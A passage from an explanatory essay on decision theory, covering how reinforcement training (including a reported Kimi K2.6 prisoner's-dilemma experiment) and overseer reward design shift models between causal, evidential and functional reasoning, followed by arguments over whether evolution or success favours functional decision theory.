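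One commenter who generally favours FDT thought it probably recommends defecting in this experiment, and another agreed, but neither explained why. FDT's recommendation depends on what the agent wants. If the agent wants the points described in the prompt, and its decision function sets the probability of cooperating in every run, FDT recommends always cooperating when a lone defector gets 2 points.

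An FDT agent that wants training to reinforce its response has no such reason to cooperate. The algorithm subtracts the group average, so the 16 grades always add up to zero, and no policy shared by all the responses does better than any other. If some of the responses might not follow the agent's decision, defecting is better. The prompts did not explain the grading, so the model had little reason to reason this way. A commenter suggested repeating the experiment with a full explanation, to help distinguish the two cases.

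Defecting in these games is therefore not evidence of causal reasoning on its own. The first commenter suggested that the model nevertheless moved towards CDT because CDT is the simplest argument for defecting and people already associate it with defection in prisoner's dilemmas.

### Policies that learning can settle on

The theory behind these results predates the experiment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its acts, such as traffic around self-driving cars. If a car's driving style varied at random from day to day, other drivers could not adjust to it, and careful driving would probably be best. But once people know that a kind of car is always careful, they may cut it off more often, so that it takes longer to arrive and loses some of the safety benefit.

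Their results concern value-based learners, which estimate the value of each act under their current policy and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows only the agent's probability p of taking one box. Taking one box is worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. The learner therefore always values taking both boxes 5 higher, even though an agent that always takes one box earns 10 and one that always takes both earns 5. Multiplying the payoffs of the donation game against a copy by 5 and then adding 5 gives these same payoffs.

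Bell and colleagues studied reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each act. They proved that any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes is among the best available, given that policy. The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every act and that its estimates become accurate. When the opponent follows the same policy as the learner, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In the donation game, the only such policy is to always keep.

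A learner can also get stuck on a poor policy when its interests do not conflict with its copy's. In one of the paper's games, two copies get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable because a copy that switches alone gets nothing, even though both would get more if they both chose A.

In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death tends to go to whichever the agent is more likely to choose. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pick each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value cannot settle on an even mixture, so its policy never converges. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as large as a win, simulated learners moved from one act to another in ever longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that the cycling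 would never stop, but could not prove it.

If the learner stops exploring, the proof also allows any policy of always taking the same act to persist, including taking one box, because the learner never finds out what reward the alternative would bring. Kimi K2.6 would likewise have stayed cooperative if it had cooperated in all 16 responses to every prompt throughout training.

The theorem does not directly cover Kimi's training, which adjusted the probabilities of whole responses without estimating a value for each act. Bell and colleagues left such policy-gradient methods for later work. The comparison of grades covers Kimi's training in the prisoner's dilemma. A commenter on the Kimi experiment made a similar argument for Newcomb's problem. If the reward is 10p, with 1 subtracted for taking only one box, responses that take both boxes always score higher, because p is the same for the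 whole group.

The results differ when a predictor responds to each act instead of the policy. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated an underwater robot that decides whether to help repair an oil leak. The payoffs are those of the donation game multiplied by 1,000, with 3,000 subtracted. In one version, the other party's act matches the robot's with a fixed probability, and an EDT agent would repair only if that probability were above 0.75. Simple learners chose to repair when it was well above this threshold and not to when it was well below. Relatedness between individual acts is above zero here, so a learner needs no theory of copies to be rewarded for cooperating.

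### Comparing whole policies

Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite studied learners that assign values directly to policies. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner earns 10 from always taking one box and 5 from always taking both, so it settles on taking one box, the policy with the highest expected payoff by EDT's standard.

Commenters on the Kimi experiment pointed out that evolution strategies, a training method, could work in the same way. The method makes many slightly altered versions of a model's weights, tests them, and moves the weights towards the versions that score highest. If each version plays against an exact copy of itself, versions that give slightly more often earn more, so giving should spread. Giving should decline if each version plays against the unaltered model.

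One participant in the discussion expected this method to teach a model to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker as well. The trainer can run the model to estimate how likely it is to pay the driver, and use that estimate to decide whether the driver rescues it. Versions that pay more often then get rescued more often and score higher. An EDT agent would refuse to pay once it was safe, so this kind of training would favour policy-level behaviour over EDT. No participant reported trying it.

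A related suggestion was that selection between models might counteract selection within them. If several companies trained models separately and customers adopted those whose copies worked best together, cooperative models would spread even when each company's training favoured defection. Which effect is stronger would depend on how much cooperation survives training and how strongly customers respond to it.

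An agent can also compare whole policies while making a decision. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents that cannot assign reliable probabilities to every possibility. An infra-Bayesian agent scores each policy by its expected payoff in the worst environment the agent considers possible, and selects the highest-scoring one.

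In this version of Newcomb's problem, one box always contains $1, and the other contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. If the agent raises its probability of taking one box by some amount, the probability that a predictor with accuracy α predicts one box rises by 2α − 1 times that amount. This factor corresponds to r, the relatedness term in Hamilton's rule. Taking one box is worthwhile if 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, which means α must exceed 0.55, and the agent correctly switched at this threshold.

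This test shows that an agent designed to evaluate policies can avoid the difficulty Bell and colleagues identified. It does not show that ordinary training would produce such an agent, because Aryal and colleagues gave theirs the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Their program also handles only small problems without a sequence of changing states.

### How the overseer calculates the reward

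Changing the reward can produce cooperation without changing how the opponent responds. If each player in the donation game receives the pair's total payoff, q + s, giving adds 1 to that player's reward even if the other player's behaviour is fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma simulated by Meyer and colleagues, learners stopped repairing when each received only its own payoff, but repaired when each received the sum of both payoffs.

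The Kimi researchers think AI companies probably already use shared rewards when they train groups of agents to work together. A shared reward would give a CDT agent a reason to cooperate too, so this training would not necessarily favour EDT or FDT. Some commenters expected that rewarding cooperation with copies would make models favour EDT or FDT more, reversing the effect seen in Kimi. Another commenter thought models might instead learn to consider what their developer would want.

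The reward may also contain a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent whose only goal is the reward it gets from an overseer, a person or program that estimates how well the agent has done.

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, and the overseer never sees what is in the boxes. An overseer that follows EDT treats the agent's choice as evidence of what is in them, so it gives a reward of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. A CDT agent will then take one box, because its choice causes the higher reward. If the overseer follows CDT, it always gives 1,000 more for taking both boxes, and even an EDT agent will take both.

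If the overseer instead bases the reward on how much money it sees the agent has received, the reward no longer depends on the overseer's theory. An EDT agent then takes one box and a CDT agent takes both. Oesterheld concludes that the overseer's theory determines the agent's choice if the reward depends only on the act, and the agent's own theory determines it if the reward depends on the observed outcome. If the reward depends on both, the two theories need to agree.

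In the Kimi experiment, each response's grade depended on what the other responses actually did, so it resembled the case where the overseer sees the outcome. An overseer that followed EDT and graded each response alone could have given 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, reasoning that a copy would probably do the same. Training would then have reinforced cooperation. But rewards based on estimates like these are less accurate than rewards based on outcomes, and Oesterheld notes that this may slow learning.

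His proofs assume the agent has already formed its beliefs, and they do not establish which decision theory real learning algorithms follow. They also exclude purely logical links between copies, although he expects the results to hold for those links too.

### What models favour without this training

Despite the pressure towards CDT in these experiments, more capable models have generally favoured EDT more. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cites Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 for this finding, along with the work by Oesterheld and colleagues that first identified the trend. When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each chose FDT in all 100 samples.

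A contributor to DTBench suggested in the comments that companies may not yet do much of the training that would favour CDT. The models' answers may also reflect what users are likely to want to hear. A commenter observed that people who ask about FDT tend to support it, and expected models to answer differently in other contexts.

The benchmark does not show how much of this support is for policy-level reasoning. Its attitude questions distinguish EDT from CDT, but they do not test updatelessness, the property that leads an FDT agent to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker. The contributor said the developers would like to add such a test but have not made it a priority.

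The models' written reasoning gives some evidence of why they cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* used another model to check this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising the model's own payoff was important throughout, and concern for joint welfare was mostly absent. As the stated similarity rose, models argued more often that similar reasoners would reach the same decision, doing so in up to 96 per cent of responses. Their cooperation therefore seems to come largely from the kind of reasoning that the Kimi experiment trained away.

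Expecting a partner to reason the same way may matter more for cooperation than knowing it is the same model. When Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), cited in the same paper, told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, cooperation depended on this expectation and not on whether the players were the same model.

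## What success under selection shows about a procedure

Models of selection show which types leave the most successors. Some writers also infer from a creature's evolved behaviour that it uses a particular decision procedure, or from a procedure's success that it is the rational one. Both inferences need assumptions that the models do not include.

### Does evolution select for FDT?

Some defenders of FDT argue that evolution favours it because selection depends on how a policy performs over a whole lifetime, not on single acts. They claim only that animals evolve to act as FDT recommends, not that animals calculate what it recommends.

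The main example is revenge. Suppose a thief can take 4 units of payoff from a victim, who can then give up 2 more to injure the thief. Thieves are good at judging character, so they rob 10 per cent of people who would retaliate and 90 per cent of people who would not. Retaliators lose 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 on average, and the others lose 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. But once robbed, a selfish CDT agent that expects no further dealings with thieves will not retaliate, because that would raise its loss from 4 to 6. An FDT agent retaliates, because the thief's prediction depends on the agent's rule for responding to theft.

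Revenge can also protect a reputation, which a CDT agent would take into account. The example therefore supports FDT only if people want revenge more than concern for reputation would justify. The argument's defenders think people do, but offer no measurements.

A related argument compares natural selection to the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, who rescues only agents that will pay afterwards, so that every agent that reaches the city pays. Proponents call such situations Parfitian filters and regard parenthood as one. A child usually survives only if its parents are disposed to care for it, and the child is likely to inherit that disposition. When it grows up and cares for its own children to its own detriment, it acts like a hitchhiker paying for a rescue that has already happened.

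Proponents extend this account to morality in general. In some experiments, people still call an act wrong after the researcher removes every harmful consequence from the story, though they cannot say why. Proponents suggest that minds with such feelings survived selection that eliminated other minds.

Critics reply that parenthood is not much like the hitchhiker's situation. The driver examines the hitchhiker and later receives the payment, whereas nobody examines a parent, and the child who receives the care has not rescued anyone. Proponents answer that all that matters is that the agent's existence depends on the disposition. But an FDT agent does not pay a driver who left it in the desert. By the same reasoning, a parent that survived its own parents' neglect would have no reason to care for its children. Proponents concede that the first caring parent in any line must have arisen by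 chance mutation. Some moral feelings may also be by-products of other useful traits, in which case no filter selected them.

### Evolved feelings and causal reasoning

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that situations resembling blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma probably came up often in human evolution. He argues that evolution could have dealt with them by changing what agents want instead of how they reason.

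Concern for its partner can lead a CDT agent to donate in the donation game. Similarly, a CDT agent that cares about its clone's prison sentence as much as its own has no reason to confess in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Pride can have the same effect in blackmail. A victim who would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit will prefer not to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Frank's honest emotions work in the same way.

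This leaves two explanations for the same behaviour, just as a selfish EDT agent and an altruistic CDT agent can both obey Hamilton's rule. Proponents of Parfitian filtering claim that their explanation is simpler. Both sides agree that selection has shaped parents, but the rival explanation also adds the child's welfare to the parent's utility function. The filtering explanation assumes only a selfish parent whose decision theory could survive selection.

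Critics answered that ordinary utility maximisation with evolved tastes is simpler, because it need not weigh outcomes that an act does not cause. They added that people's choices reveal their tastes, whereas a selfish utility function that never produces selfish behaviour would be hard to measure. Proponents replied that choices do not determine a unique utility function. Someone who reaches for an apple instead of an orange may prefer apples, or may like both equally and think the apple is easier to get.

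If that reply is right, parents' behaviour cannot establish the proponents' account either. Their claim that it is simpler also depends on leaving the decision theory unspecified, since "able to survive selection" covers a class of theories and does not identify which one parents use. A complete account would have to explain why parents look after their own children and not the neighbours', and that explanation may be as complex as a description of parental love. Proponents accept that love moves parents to act, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether to classify love as a value or as part of the decision procedure.

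### Situations that separate the explanations

The two explanations imply different behaviour when a predictor's accuracy varies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment for 0.09 per cent of agents that would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter. If her error rate is above 0.1 per cent, it pays.

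A CDT agent with enough pride refuses at any error rate, because the sender's accuracy no longer affects the consequences once the letter has arrived. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the agent's pride costs it $10,000 on average, ten times what the FDT agent pays. One could test for revenge similarly, by telling victims that the thief chose them at random and could not have known how they would respond. An angry CDT agent would still retaliate, but a selfish FDT agent would not.

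Most evolutionary models contain a single game, so they cannot distinguish procedures that choose the same act in it. In *Smart Representations*, Galeazzi and Franke therefore had choice mechanisms compete across many games. A choice mechanism combines a way of representing a decision situation with a method for choosing an act based on that representation. In their case study, representing situations in terms of regret could be an evolutionary advantage, even though regret differs from fitness. Regret is the difference between what an agent gets and the most it could have got, given what its partner did.

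A simplified calculation, not taken from their paper, shows how minimising regret can help. Suppose one act yields 9 or 2, depending on what the partner does, and another yields 4 or 3. An agent that maximises its worst-case payoff picks the second act, because 3 is more than 2. An agent that minimises its greatest possible regret picks the first, because the most it could regret is 1, compared with 5 for the second. If the partner is equally likely to do either thing, the regret-minimising agent averages 5.5 and the other 3.5. When all four payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 10, the averages are about 6.17 and 6.00.

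Successful agents therefore need not want what selection rewards. But their choices may not reveal how they reason, even across a wide range of games. In games with two acts for each player, minimising the greatest regret leads to the same choices as maximising expected fitness while treating the partner's two acts as equally likely, so selection on such games could never favour one mechanism over the other. Both also decline to donate in the donation game against an exact copy. Comparing CDT with FDT would require a model with games against copies and at least one mechanism that uses the resemblance between the players.

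Franke and Galeazzi define a choice principle as a function that takes a game and returns the acts an agent might choose. They ask which principles succeed on average, including some that involve limited reasoning about other minds. Two procedures that return the same acts in every game therefore count as the same choice principle, but selection can still favour one of them if it takes less time or energy to run.

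This cost can also favour feelings over flexible reasoning when the two lead to different acts. Suppose an agent plays 90 per cent of its donation games against its copy at the usual cost of 1, 5 per cent against its copy at a cost of 1.5, and 5 per cent against a stranger who always keeps. A CDT agent that values its partner's payoff at 0.6 of its own gives to the stranger, losing 1, and keeps in the higher-cost game with its copy, forgoing 0.5. It therefore earns 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.075 less per game than a selfish FDT agent that can tell the situations apart. If working out FDT's answer lowers an agent's payoff by more than 0.075 per game, the CDT agent leaves more successors. More discriminating feelings, such as affection that fades towards partners who never give, would reduce the gap.

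### Is the successful procedure the rational one?

The second inference, from success to rationality, does not depend on evolution. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes Yudkowsky's advice to "start by looking at the agents who leave with a lot of money" and infer from them what is reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this test to problems they call "fair", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They say FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in all such problems, though they have no formal definition of fairness.

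They list the philosopher David Gauthier among their predecessors. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that people who always maximise their own utility do worse than "constrained maximisers", who will keep mutually beneficial agreements with others like themselves. In the donation game, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other can agree to give and earn 1 each, while an agent that everyone knows would break the agreement earns 0. As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier held that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it gives the highest attainable utility, and that it is then rational to act on it towards others who have it.

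McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* notes that Gauthier limited this conclusion to certain conditions and required the agreement to be fair. Gauthier later made the test of success more general. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* reports that Gauthier thought the correct theory is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if people obeyed it.

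Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argued that a good reason to acquire a disposition does not make every later act that follows from it rational. For example, someone might have good reason to take a pill that makes them keep promises whatever the consequences, and still make a mistake each time they keep a ruinous promise. Gauthier conceded that an act required by such a disposition may be worse for the agent, and that the agent may know this.

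*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes a similar point about belief. If someone pays people to sincerely believe the conclusion of a bad argument, believing it makes them richer without making the argument any better. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a comparable objection about "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet and would do well if a predictor rewarded only agents that follow it. They reply that this test would be unfair in a way that Newcomb's problem is not.

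### Two measures of success

Schwarz questions whether FDT agents do better. He uses the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Here one box holds $1,000 and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. In his account, unlike in Topper's simulation, an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even when it sees that the other box is empty. The table gives the results if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

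| | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| How often it sees the million | 1% | 99% |
| What it gets when it sees the million | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| What it gets when the box is empty | $1,000 | $0 |
| Average over all its games | $11,000 | $990,000 |

The CDT agent gets $1,000 more whatever it sees, but its average payoff is much lower because it usually sees an empty box. Schwarz thinks a theory of rational choice should do well across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that standard, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits he cannot prove that his standard is better.

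One commenter on Schwarz's critique objected that if the predictor never makes mistakes, a CDT agent can never see the million, so it cannot succeed in that situation. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors, and agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. Selection also works on that average, as in Topper's contest, but this does not settle which rows of the table matter for rationality.

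Another commenter compared thought experiments to software tests, which a correct decision theory should pass without any change to the agent's goals. On this view, giving the agent pride or sympathy only hides the faults of CDT. Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing. Natural selection can improve behaviour by changing either goals or strategies, so it is not limited by the commenter's distinction between them.

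Decision theorists also dispute what makes a problem fair. Schwarz points out that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, but the FDT agent always loses. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair and compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent facing its own copy, but they do not know a principled way to make such adjustments. Selection does not adjust for unfairness. If a parasite attacks animals that behave in the most common way, the common type has fewer successors.

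In Schwarz's most unusual example, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. CDT recommends not having them, and a CDT agent in his position has a much happier life.

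Commenters objected that the father could not have faced exactly the same choice unless his own father had too, and so on for ever. Schwarz replied that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father's choice was the same. One commenter also thought the comparison unfair because FDT agents and CDT agents have different payoffs in this problem.

Schwarz uses the case to show that FDT agents can do worse than CDT agents, but natural selection would favour the FDT agents, because they have children who may inherit the procedure and the CDT agents have none. The man's reasoning also closely resembles the reasoning that proponents of Parfitian filtering use to explain parental care. A procedure's evolutionary success is therefore poor evidence in an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's, which measures success by the agent's own utility.

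### Choosing a procedure in advance

Schwarz does accept that it is sensible to take long-run effects into account by asking which decision rule an engineer should install in an agent to give it the most utility over its lifetime. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself faces the same question and would often replace CDT with another rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent would bind itself to take only one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction. It would also pay for a binding commitment to refuse blackmail. It would not bind itself to give up smoking in the lesion case, because this would not reduce its risk of cancer. An FDT agent does not want to replace its procedure in any of these cases, and as far as they know, this is true in all fair problems.

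The CDT agent would not install FDT, however, because it considers only what the installation would cause. If it rewrites itself on Monday and a predictor will examine it on Tuesday, it would choose a procedure that takes one box. If the predictor examined it on Sunday, the rewrite cannot change what is in the box, so it would choose a procedure that takes both boxes. An FDT agent would take one box in either case, provided both predictions depend on its decision function.

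Copies raise the same issue. An updateless CDT agent defects against its twin, and for the same reason a CDT agent would not adopt a rule of giving to an existing copy. But if the agent is copied only after it rewrites itself, a rule of giving to those later copies raises its payoff in the donation game from 0 to 1.

Mutation has a similar limit, since an organism's descendants can inherit a new mutation but its existing sisters do not acquire it. One defender of the lifetime-policy argument came to a weaker claim along these lines, that selection favours the policy an organism would have wanted to commit to at its last mutation. The defender then doubted that claim too, since relatives may cooperate because they share goals rather than because their decisions are linked.

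The best decision procedure for an engineer to install also depends on the agent's environment. If someone is going to punish agents for using FDT, the engineer should install something else. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. Where they are common, as in Topper's second contest, his agent would lose to FDT agents.

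### Different theories for evolution and for choice

Skyrms uses Jeffrey's formula to calculate fitness, but he does not take its success as support for EDT. He helped develop CDT, and he holds that evolution and rational choice require different theories when there is correlation. In his view, an individual deciding what to do should consider what its act will cause.

One reason for the difference is that in evolutionary game theory, as Skyrms puts it, "the real players are the strategies", which persist as individuals are replaced. Suppose everyone in a large population is paired with a clone and gives. If one individual keeps on a single occasion, it gets 2 instead of 1, and the average payoff from giving hardly changes. If the strategy changes from giving to keeping, everyone who has it gets 0 instead of 1.

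Under CDT, an individual considers the effects of changing only its own choice. Under FDT, it considers a change in every run of its decision function, which is much like changing the strategy in everyone who carries it. Fitness is an average over all those carriers, so, like FDT, it reflects a change in the whole strategy. But the success of Jeffrey's formula in biology does not show whether an individual who wants only its own payoff should reason as though its choice changed the whole strategy, which is the question that divides CDT from FDT.
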